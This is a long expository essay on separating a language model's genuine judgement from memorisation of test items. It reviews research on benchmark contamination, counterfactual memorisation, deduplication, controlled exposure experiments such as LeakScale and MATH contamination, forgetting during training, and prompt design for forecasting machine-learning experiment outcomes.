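# Measuring a model's intuition without measuring its memory of the test

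## What a model's intuition is, and how seen examples distort its measurement

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its intuition is its ability to judge cases it has not seen before, such as whether an experiment will succeed. Researchers usually measure such abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share the model gets right. But the text the model learned from may contain those questions or close copies of them, and then a model can score as well by remembering the answers as by judging the cases.

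A famous puzzle from psychology illustrates the difficulty. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. If a model immediately replies "5 cents" without showing any working, an observer can't tell from the reply alone whether the model has a good feel for how such prices divide or has already read the puzzle and its solution.

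In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave trick questions like these to OpenAI's models of the time. They thought it likely that the training text contained the classic puzzles and their solutions, so they prepared 200 new ones. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, so the camera costs 20 cents. Even when the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without any explanation, it solved 88% of the 150 numerical puzzles. They credited it with "well-developed intuition".

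The new wording rules out simple recall of the classic puzzle and its answer of 5 cents. But the model may still have read many bat-and-ball puzzles with different details, all of which can be solved by subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the result. Whether a method learned from near-identical puzzles counts as intuition or as memory of the test depends on the definition of intuition, and researchers don't all define it the same way.

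### Two senses of the word

Some researchers use "intuition" to mean speed. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a model's "intuitive ability to respond efficiently with minimal token usage" (a token is a word or part of a word). The term System 1 comes from psychology, where it means fast, automatic thinking, in contrast to the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. In the strictest tests of speed, like the one on ChatGPT-4, the model may not write out any reasoning.

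Others use "intuition" to mean foresight, or predicting something about a case before there is any evidence on it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, give a model a description of a dataset and several ways of training a neural network on it, and ask it to predict, without running any of them, which will perform best. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ask a model how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program will raise or lower the program's score. They judge the model's intuition by how closely its forecasts track the real results, and they let it reason at length before answering.

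So a forecast can take pages of reasoning, and a quick answer can be about something settled, such as the price of a ball. In practice the two senses sometimes overlap. Ren and colleagues found that longer reasoning rarely changed a model's forecast, which suggests that the slow answer was mostly the quick one with more words. But Bansal and colleagues saw their strongest models improve with more reasoning.

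Here, a model's intuition means its judgement of a case based on what it learned in general, rather than on having seen that case. This definition depends on the source of the judgement, not its speed, so it applies to both kinds of test. A test that demands an answer without reasoning measures quick judgement, and a forecasting test measures foresight, but either one measures intuition in this sense only if the tester has accounted for recall.

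Neither kind of test rules out recall by itself. Banning working doesn't stop a model from giving a memorised answer, because a memorised answer needs no working. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that a model that gets a mathematics question right without reasoning may have memorised the answer, or may have a real ability to work it out internally, which they nickname a "superpower". Forecasting tests have the same weakness, because a model that has read the write-up of an experiment can recall the result instead of forecasting it. Ren and colleagues made up their datasets for this reason, since the models might have read about real ones in training.

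### Intuition as recognition

Intuition itself seems to consist of memory, which makes measuring it awkward. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon imagines an expert cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly and adds that she has no systematic rules and goes by intuition and experience. Simon thought her reply was a good statement of the theory of expert performance. The situation supplies a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition, he wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". It feels mysterious only because people have no conscious access to the process, just as they recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features they recognised it by.

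Simon modelled this with if-then rules. When a doctor notices certain symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind, and the diagnosis brings a course of treatment to mind. In his model, an expert has something like an indexed encyclopedia in memory and can add slower analysis. His evidence for how well experts perform with little analysis comes from chess. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and hardly looks ahead, but plays only a little worse than in a tournament.

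Language models show something similar on a small scale. Hagendorff and colleagues took an older model that solved none of the bat-and-ball puzzles and showed it solved puzzles of the same type before each new one. With 30 solved puzzles, it got about 78% right, still without writing out any reasoning. If intuition comes from examples in this way, a measurement that removed everything a model gets from examples would also remove the intuition.

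Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), both accepted Simon's definition of intuition and drew from it two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment has to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because the price would already reflect any valid public information.

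The nurse has never seen this infant before, but she recognises a pattern common to many infants. Similarly, a child who has learned what dogs look like will recognise a dog she has never seen. This kind of recognition relies entirely on stored examples, but it still meets the definition of intuition, which requires only a judgement about an unseen case.

The two conditions also give a rough check on a model's score. If a field offers only weak cues, nobody should do very well in it, so a model that scores very high on past cases, such as naming the shares that rose in some month five years ago, has more likely remembered the outcomes than predicted them. The check is rough because it is often unclear how predictable a field is. Kahneman and Klein point out that when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasting, nobody could be sure that the experts would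 do no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

Asking the judge whether an intuition is sound doesn't help much either. About half the students at top American universities, and up to 90% at less selective ones, get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, and many of them never check the answer that came to mind. Kahneman and Klein conclude that no subjective marker separates sound intuitions from unsound ones, and that the safe way to assess an intuition is to examine the environment and the judge's history of learning in it. For a language model, that history is the training data, which outsiders can seldom read.

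### A stored answer and a learned pattern

"Not memorised" can mean that only a question's wording is new, or that its numbers and answer are new too. A question from Lan and colleagues shows the difference. In the first version, Jack has a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the average number of pages per book is 160. In the second, Maria has a pile of tomes, and the numbers and the answer stay the same. In the third, Emily has a stack of 5 notebooks that is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer becomes 270.

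A model that has only stored the answer "160" for this sort of question will get the question about Jack right, probably the one about Maria too, and the one about Emily wrong. A model that has learned the pattern (thickness times pages per inch, divided by the number of books) will get all three right. Since a single reply can't distinguish the two, a test has to change the facts that determine the answer and check whether the model's answer changes with them. Researchers also use the memorisation score, which is the chance of a right answer when the example was in training minus the chance when it was left out.

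Many cases fall between these two. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test built on records of exercise classes, in which the model can get the answer by working out the day of the week from a date. A search of the training data found no exact match for the records, but it did find 844 records from unrelated tables that paired dates with weekdays. A model could therefore recall the weekday without understanding how calendars work, and a check for copied rows would miss this.

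A model can also learn patterns that are too narrow. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Olmo 3, on "semantic duplicates" of half the items in a reasoning benchmark. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, of which the model had seen no duplicates. So the model had learned more than stored answers, and what it learned carried over to new questions. It did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. The researchers use "shallow generalisation" to mean gains that reach unseen items of the same test but not related tests. The detective puzzles are weak evidence that the gains don't reach related tests, since Olmo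 3 was close to guessing on them before the training and may have found them too hard.

Whether shallow generalisation counts as intuition depends on what the tester wants to claim. It may as well count if the tester only wants to know how the model will do on more questions from the same source, but it is not enough if the tester wants to know whether the model can reason. Psychologists have long had a name for this issue.

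Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 benchmarks for language models, with 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the test was valid. When an ability has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least saying what it is not, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". They also note that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer.

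*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) makes the same point with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. It counts prior exposure as contamination only when the exposure lets the system reach the score by a route other than the claimed ability. Knowing the weekdays by heart, for example, spoils a test of calendar arithmetic but not a test of whether the model fills in tables correctly. This seems right, and it means a tester has to state the claim before anyone can say whether the score is contaminated. Here, the claim is that the model has intuition about research results it has not read.

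### How test examples reach a model

The training data are everything a model learns from. The test set is the collection of examples that somebody then scores it on. A held-out set is stricter, because developers keep its examples out of training and out of every choice they make while developing the model. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

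These terms come from a time when the designer of a test usually fixed both the training set and the test set and could keep them apart. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed. Developers now choose their own training data, much of it from the web, and often do not release it, while other people write the tests and often put them online. Test questions get into the training data when developers collect web pages. The material behind the questions may also have been public already, as with tests built on Wikipedia articles. Finally, anyone who runs a test through a company's online service gives the company the questions, which it may store and later train on.

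Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined 30 models with results from before September 2024 and found that developers had published enough about the overlap between training and test data for only 9. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their own analysis. The researchers also describe how, in 2023, OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. It later emerged that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The samples were small, and newer problems may differ in difficulty, but such a large drop is hard to explain without memorization.

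Contamination, in the broad sense, is any route by which test examples, their answers or close copies reach the model before or during the test. The main routes are these:

- Exact copies: the training data contain the test question word for word, often with its answer.
- Rewordings: the training data contain the same question in other words, and the answer carries over.
- Practice on the same type of task: the model trains on many problems built like those in the test and picks up habits that work there and perhaps nowhere else.
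- Examples in the prompt: the tester shows the model solved cases just before the question, and they give the trick away.
- Repeated selection on the test score: developers try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best, so the test shapes the model even if no question from it enters the training data.

Few would dispute that a model's score is distorted if it has seen copies of the test questions. The effect of practice is harder to judge, because practice is also how anyone acquires intuition, and shallow generalisation blurs the line between the two. Solved examples in a prompt are likewise a normal way to explain a task, but they can also make a score misleading. Hagendorff and colleagues used puzzles of this type: if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? The older model got 2% of these right with no examples and 92% after two.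 This gain need not reflect better judgement, because anyone can solve every puzzle of this type by repeating the number of hours in the question, and two examples are enough to suggest doing so.

Selection on the score doesn't require bad faith. Bean and colleagues observe that when a benchmark becomes popular, people keep trying to improve on it, and that the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it.

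Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedies fail against it. They find that keeping the test items private prevents only direct contamination, where the items themselves get into the training data in some form. A private test set does not help if the model has read the documents the items were based on, learned how an event turned out, or absorbed the general template of the questions. It also does not stop a model from finding the answer during the test by searching the web or reading files that the testers left accessible.

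Questions about research results are especially vulnerable to memorization, because even a new question can have a published answer. For example, an unpublished question might ask which of two treatments did better in a trial. If a journal published the trial before the model's training cutoff, the model's answer may come from memory rather than intuition.

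## The score a model would have had without the example

Suppose a model names the right treatment in the question about the trial. To find out how much the published result helped, one could train the same model again on the same data without that result, then repeat the question. The model's intuition on this question is its expected score after this retraining. The definition uses an expected score because two training runs on the same data start from different random settings and produce slightly different models, and one may answer correctly where the other fails. Averaging these expected scores over a whole test gives the number a tester wants.

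The second model would still have been trained on all the other trials, so the comparison removes the memory of one case without removing what the model learned from the rest.

### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made this comparison for programs that recognise what a picture shows. They used a definition that Feldman had proposed a year earlier:

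mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, for *h* from *A*(*S*)] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, for *h* from *A*(*S* without *i*)]

- *S* is the training data, a list of cases with their right answers. Example number *i* consists of the case *x*ᵢ and the answer *y*ᵢ.
- *A* is the training procedure, and *h* is a model that comes out of it. *h*(*x*ᵢ) is that model's answer to case *i*.
- Pr is a probability over the chance events in training. In practice, it is the share of training runs that produce a model with the right answer.
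- The first probability is for training on all the data, and the second is for training on everything except example *i*.

The second probability is the model's intuition on that example, and the difference between the two is its memorisation score. A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only if it was trained on it. A score near 0 means training on the example made little difference, either because it is so easy that the model gets it right anyway or because it is so hard that the model fails even after training on it. A low memorisation score is therefore not a sign of good intuition.

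Suppose a model answers questions about research results correctly 90% of the time when they were in its training data, and 60% of the time when they weren't. The memorisation score is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If the training data contained half of the test, the observed score is halfway between the two, or 75%, while the model's intuition is 60%. The exposure effect, meaning the change in the test score that training on the test's examples caused, is 15 points. In general:

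observed score = intuition + (share of the test seen × average memorisation score of the seen questions)

A tester usually knows only the observed score. A score of 75% could come from a model with an intuition of 75% that had not seen the test, or from one with an intuition of 70% that had seen a fifth of the test and gained 25 points on those questions.

If we know how many test questions a model saw, we can calculate a minimum score on the others, even if we don't know how much it gained from seeing them. For example, if it saw 10 of 100 questions and got 75 right, at most 10 of those right answers were to questions it had seen, so it got at least 65 of the other 90 right, or 72%. If it saw 50 questions, we know only that it got at least 25 of the other 50 right. These figures describe the whole test only if the seen and unseen questions are equally hard.

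### Why nobody retrains the model for every question

Measuring the second probability directly means removing one example, training many models without it, and repeating this for every example. An estimate with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example. For a collection of 50,000 pictures, that is 5 million runs.

Feldman and Zhang found a method that needs less computation. They trained each model on a random 70% of the pictures, so each picture was in the training data of about 70% of the models and missing from the rest. The same models could therefore be used for every picture. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 4,000 for each of two smaller collections. The method measures a slightly different quantity, because each model has less data to learn from, but it is close enough to be useful.

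In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text. They took about 2 million documents from each of three collections and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared how many tokens the models trained on it predicted correctly with how many the other models did.

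Their models had about 112 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's language model Llama 3 405B has more than 3,000 times as many. Training hundreds of copies of a model that size just to check a test score would be too expensive.

Retraining only part of a model can lead a tester to mistake nearly all of its memory for intuition. Feldman and Zhang kept most of a network that had already trained on all the pictures and retrained only its last layer, which was 720 times faster than full retraining. This shortcut found only 38 pictures with a memorisation score above 0.25, whereas full retraining had found 18,099. The earlier layers had already absorbed the pictures, so the supposedly clean models still carried the memory of them.

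### Removing the example but not its copies

Even unlimited retraining would not be enough to find this score, because training data often contain the same text many times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word English sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a standard collection of web text. Removing one copy would have almost no effect, because the model would still be trained on the others.

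If the training data contains near-copies of a test question, the leave-one-out score stays high after the question is removed, and the tester credits the model with too much intuition. In the experiment by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, a text in capital letters about discrimination against Jewish job applicants had a memorisation score of 0.65, while two notices to investors about new stock options scored only 0.04. The notices were almost identical apart from the company and the figures, so a model trained without one of them had probably read others like it.

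Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much text a model can still reproduce when exact copies of it are removed from the training data. They trained a language model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce exactly from the first half. A model with 1.6 billion parameters could do this for about 150,000 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of the passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them word for word. The researchers checked a few of these at random and found near-copies of each one in the training data.

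They then deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. After this, the model could still complete about 1% of the passages, and a larger share of these than before were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model that can continue such a count has learned to count, so the strictest removal came closest to leaving only general learning. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later repeated this line of work in *Train Once, Answer All* and found that a model completed 74.4% of the passages in their experiment without having seen them word for word.

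When the example is a research result, leaving it out requires removing every text that reveals the result, including the abstract, the press release, news stories and later reviews. Some of these will be semantic duplicates that share almost no phrases with the test question.

But a tester can remove too much. Feldman and Zhang also measured how much each training picture helped with each test picture. The strongest effects almost always came from near-copies or photos from the same series. More than 80% of the effects were weaker, and these usually came from similar pictures in different series. When the researchers removed from one collection all the training pictures that had a notable effect, accuracy on the test pictures that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%. Some of what the model lost was legitimate experience, since one picture of a rare kind of thing can be all a model has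 to go on when it meets another. An earlier trial of a similar drug is also legitimate experience, so a tester should leave it in.

### Exposing a model on purpose

Nobody can remove an example from a finished model, so several researchers have added examples instead and compared the model's score with and without them.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used new programming tasks for this, in Python and in SQL, a language for querying databases. In one kind of task, a program must keep the records whose value reaches some threshold. The model sees the task, a unique key and four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9). A private list assigns one of the four to the key, and nothing in the task reveals which. The model picks a threshold, and a computer runs the program with that threshold on hidden data. The choice counts as right only if every output matches the intended one. Singh made 2,048 such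 task families, half in each language, and ran the programs to check that exactly one choice worked in each family.

He then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without changing the original model. Adapter A learned the private answers for half of the families, adapter B learned those for the other half, and both trained on the same filler material. So every family had one adapter that had seen the answer and one that hadn't, and he always compared their scores on the same tasks. Differences in difficulty could not explain the result, and neither could the general effect of extra training, since both adapters had that.

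Singh did this with Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. He also tested each task in a reworded form and in a restructured form, which renamed the tables and columns of the database or the fields of the Python records. The effects in the table are in percentage points.

| Model and language | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Effect | Effect after rewording | Effect after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
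| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewording hardly changed them. Restructuring cut two of them by about half or more and left the other two roughly as they were.

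A model that hasn't seen the questions can only guess among the four choices, because it has no way to work out the answer, and the unexposed scores were close to 25%. The second term of the memorisation formula is therefore known in advance, which almost never happens with real questions, and any part of a score above 25% is memory. This makes LeakScale good for checking whether exposure changes scores at all, and it could also be used to test proposed methods of detecting or removing contamination.

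Tasks with arbitrary answers can't measure intuition, because there is nothing in them to have intuition about. They also can't show how memory combines with a half-formed judgement, which is what a tester would want to know. By contrast, a model might answer a question about a research result correctly 60% of the time from general knowledge, and exposure to the question could then add at most 40 points.

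The sizes of the effects don't carry over to other tests. Singh repeated each record 32 times in training and ran the adapters at between 28% and 44% of full strength. Other settings would probably have given different numbers. He trained only one adapter for each combination of model, language and half of the tasks, so the results don't show how much the effects vary between training runs. He describes the results as effects of a controlled kind of exposure, not as an estimate of what ordinary web text does.

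The results after rewording also need some care because the key stayed the same in all three forms of a task. A model that had linked the key to its answer could still use that link when the surrounding text changed. A reworded question about a trial has no such key, although a drug's name or the trial's acronym might help a model recall the answer in a similar way.

### How many copies it takes

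LeakScale used a single dose, whereas *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) varied it. The researchers trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test into the training text. MATH has 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and the model has to write out a solution to each. The researchers held the total amount of text constant, so the copies replaced ordinary web pages.

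With up to about 10 copies, the models scored hardly better than models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores rose close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The team then rewrote the problems in two ways, changing only the wording in one version and only the numbers and the answer in the other (a matched variant). Scores on both versions fell to the level of the clean models, close to zero. In the formula, the first probability was near 1 and the second near 0, so almost the whole score came from memory.

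A few copies of the test left traces even where the scores didn't change. The researchers also measured how improbable the correct solutions were according to each model's probabilities, which is more sensitive than counting right answers. For almost every model, a single copy of the test pushed this measure below the minimum they had estimated for clean training with unlimited computing power. That estimate is uncertain because it extends a curve fitted to five small models. Still, the result suggests that a model can pass a check based on its score while retaining traces of the test.

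The rewording result looks like the opposite of LeakScale's, where the effect survived. Differences between the tests could explain this. LeakScale's models were much larger, the key remained in place, and the model only had to pick one of four values. By contrast, a small model that has stored a solution as a string of words has to find the start of the string and reproduce the rest without a mistake.

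This also explains what Schaeffer and colleagues found when they changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely one. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of lightly exposed models roughly in half, but it cut those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of clean models. The researchers call a high temperature a "truth serum". When tokens are picked more randomly, a single unlucky one can derail a memorised solution, and the model may not recover.

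Raising the temperature is less effective at exposing memorisation when the answer is short. For the largest model with 316 copies, going from temperature 0 to 1 lowered the score by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A judgement about a research result may be a single word, so extra randomness will probably do little to expose a memorised one. It also lowers scores that don't come from memorisation, so the score at a high temperature can't be used to measure the model's intuition.

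### What further training does

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained some of their models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. This improved clean models' predictions of the test solutions but worsened those of heavily exposed models, because the copies made up a smaller share of their training text. The effect switched from improvement to decline at 32 copies for the smallest models and at one copy for models with 93 million parameters.

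Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of the desired behaviour, here the separate practice problems that come with MATH. It improved the test results of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, made no difference at 10, and worsened the results of those that had seen more. On the problems with changed numbers, though, it improved the models' predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily exposed models were getting better at mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the test. A tester who looked only at the test would have wrongly concluded that their ability had declined.

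In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues had already studied forgetting with multiple-choice questions. They pooled seven benchmarks and kept 10,000 questions out of the training data. They inserted the others into it at random places, up to 144 times each. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla" after the model that popularized it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of copies.

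| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 to 16 points here, but 10 added almost nothing on MATH. A multiple-choice question is less demanding because the right option only has to look slightly more likely than the wrong ones. Questions about research results often take this form (which treatment did better, or whether a change helped), so they may be about as sensitive to repeated copies.

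This design takes less compute than training a separate model for each dose, but it works only if seeing one question doesn't help with another. The team found near-copies within and between all the benchmarks and removed thousands of questions. As a check, they compared a clean model with one that had scored over 97% on the questions it had seen. On the 10,000 unseen questions, the clean model scored 41.9% and the other scored 42.2%, so the unseen questions gave a fair estimate of what the model could do without exposure. In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, however, the score on the unseen half of the benchmark rose too, so it would have overstated what the model could do before it practised.

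Bordt and colleagues mainly found that the benefit of having seen test questions shrinks with further training. For a model with 124 million parameters, seeing questions 12 times added 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla amount of text. After 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the effect was too small to detect. In another experiment, they put all the copies into one early stretch of training. After five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen.

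They saw much the same in a larger model. They showed a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, each of four benchmarks four times. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed its normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. No significant effect remained on two of the benchmarks, and an effect of about 2 points remained on the other two.

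Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. What the model learned at one step shrinks along with the rest. After *T* further steps, the share that remains is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

where λ is the strength of the decay and each γ is the learning rate at that step, meaning the size of the adjustments. If γλ were 0.0001 throughout, 37% of the original contribution would remain after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. The models in the experiments forgot even faster than this. Applying the formula to published training settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They could not test this directly on models of that size, so it is an informed guess.

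Bordt and Pawelczyk confirmed the main result at a somewhat larger scale. To save money, they ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run on 210 billion tokens, after checking that the experiments did not interfere with one another. The model's score rose by about 1 point on questions it had seen 4 times and by 19 points on questions it had seen 144 times.

### When the effect of exposure lasts

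These findings are more compatible than they first appear. Both Schaeffer and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues found that training on large amounts of new text weakens the effect of earlier exposure. LeakScale's adapters learned the answers in a separate, late round of training, and no further training followed. A test that leaks into the last stage of a model's training is therefore more like LeakScale's case, while one that leaks in near the start is more like the forgetting experiments.

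The later text also has to be new. When Bordt and colleagues kept training a model on the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before it was complete. Their model with 7 billion parameters also needed about six times as much text to forget as a model one-sixth its size, so a large model that trains on relatively little text will forget less.

The effect was largest for questions whose copies were spread evenly over the whole of training, not for those the model saw last. All of the forgetting experiments used exact copies. Bordt and colleagues left out reworded ones because they doubted that their small models could make use of them, and they cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from rephrased test questions.

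A model may have forgotten an obscure research finding that it read once, early in a long training run. It has probably kept a famous one, because reviews, news stories and later papers repeat the finding in different words throughout training.

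## Asking for the judgement without giving away the answer

A model can name the right result without having read about it or judged anything if the prompt gives the answer away. The prompt is all the text a tester sends with a question, including the instructions, the background and any solved examples. The tester has to decide what kind of answer to ask for, whether the model may reason first, how much background to supply and whether to include solved examples. Each decision changes what the score measures and can give away the answer.

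### A choice between two options

The simplest question describes two experiments and asks the model which did better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to compare pairs of research ideas from conference papers. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare pairs of programs that AI agents (models that write and run code on their own) wrote for 26 machine-learning tasks. Pairing the 895 programs within each task gave 18,438 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 58.8%.

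Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the practical ceiling is well below 100%. Zheng and colleagues also ran the programs on validation data and picked whichever scored higher, and their picks matched the final ranking only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore improved on guessing by about half as much as hours of computing could.

Asking a model to choose between two cases shows whether it can put them in order, but not how large it thinks the difference is. The question can also leak the answer through features unrelated to the options' merit. If the better program usually came first, a model that tended to pick the first option would beat 50% without any judgement, so Zheng and colleagues balanced the winner's position. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) ask about every pair in both orders and count a preference only if the two answers agree. Comparing five candidates this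 way takes 20 questions.

Length and complexity can also give the answer away, so any test of this kind needs a baseline that guesses from such features alone. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the more complex program. It was right 50.8% of the time, so complexity was no help on these pairs.

In *Rehearse*, each candidate comes with a written reason why it should work. This makes sense for Ji and Ding's purpose of choosing experiments. In a test of intuition, the reason would leak the result if its writer already knew it. Even if the writer didn't know, the model might rate a candidate highly because the explanation is persuasive, not because the idea is good.

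A tester can also ask for a ranking of more than two options. Rank correlation is a fairer measure of these rankings than how often the model puts the best option first, because guessing also finds the best option less often in a longer list. The correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With five programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 put the best one first only 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that the model can't keep its judgements consistent over longer lists, but its rank correlation stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 for lists of every length, so its judgement was about equally weak throughout.

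### The probability of each text

A tester can measure a model's expectations without asking it a question. The tester writes two versions of a text, such as a trial summary with the real result and the same summary with the result reversed, and checks which version the model gives the higher probability. BrainBench, a test about neuroscience findings, works this way. The method measures an immediate expectation because the model writes out no reasoning. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

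This kind of score is especially sensitive to memory, because a model gives a high probability to text it was trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues could detect from a model's probabilities that it had been trained on a single copy of a test, even when the model's ordinary score had hardly changed. Careless editing can also give away the answer. If the reversed result clashes with a later sentence, the model may give the original a higher probability merely because it is more coherent.

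### A numerical estimate

Asking for a number shows how large an effect the model expects, but the numbers may not reveal which of two cases the model thinks is better. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the progress curves of two training runs and asked which settings had produced which curve. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time. When the researchers instead worked out the match from the models' numerical forecasts, the results were close to guessing. A tester should therefore use the type of question that fits the claim being tested.

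Bansal and colleagues measure intuition by how closely a model's forecasts track results, and they asked for the forecasts as numbers. They took eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past contests on the website Kaggle, where people compete to write the best program for a dataset. The tasks include predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. For each task, the researchers started with a program that would have placed near the middle of the contest, so there was room to make it better or worse.

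Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each proposed four changes to this program. They then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs, making 12 ideas per model for each task, or 288 in all. Each model implemented and ran its own ideas. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, which left 269.

If every idea had been an attempt to improve the score, a model could have done well by always predicting an improvement. The researchers therefore asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. These had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith, and the description could not hint at the expected direction.

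Five models then made predictions: the three that had proposed ideas, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3. For each idea, the model saw the task, the complete current program and its score, the proposed change, and the exact code edits. It had to predict the new score.

The tasks use different scales. A change of 0.01 can be large for a measure that runs from 0 to 1 but is tiny for an error in dollars. Bansal and colleagues therefore converted every change:

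normalised change = (new score − old score) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task, a measure of their typical spread. The researchers reversed the sign where a lower score is better, so a positive change is always an improvement. For example, one idea lowered a program's error from 0.432 to 0.361, an improvement of 0.071. If σ on that task were 0.05, the normalised change would be +1.42σ. The researchers divided the predicted changes by the same σ.

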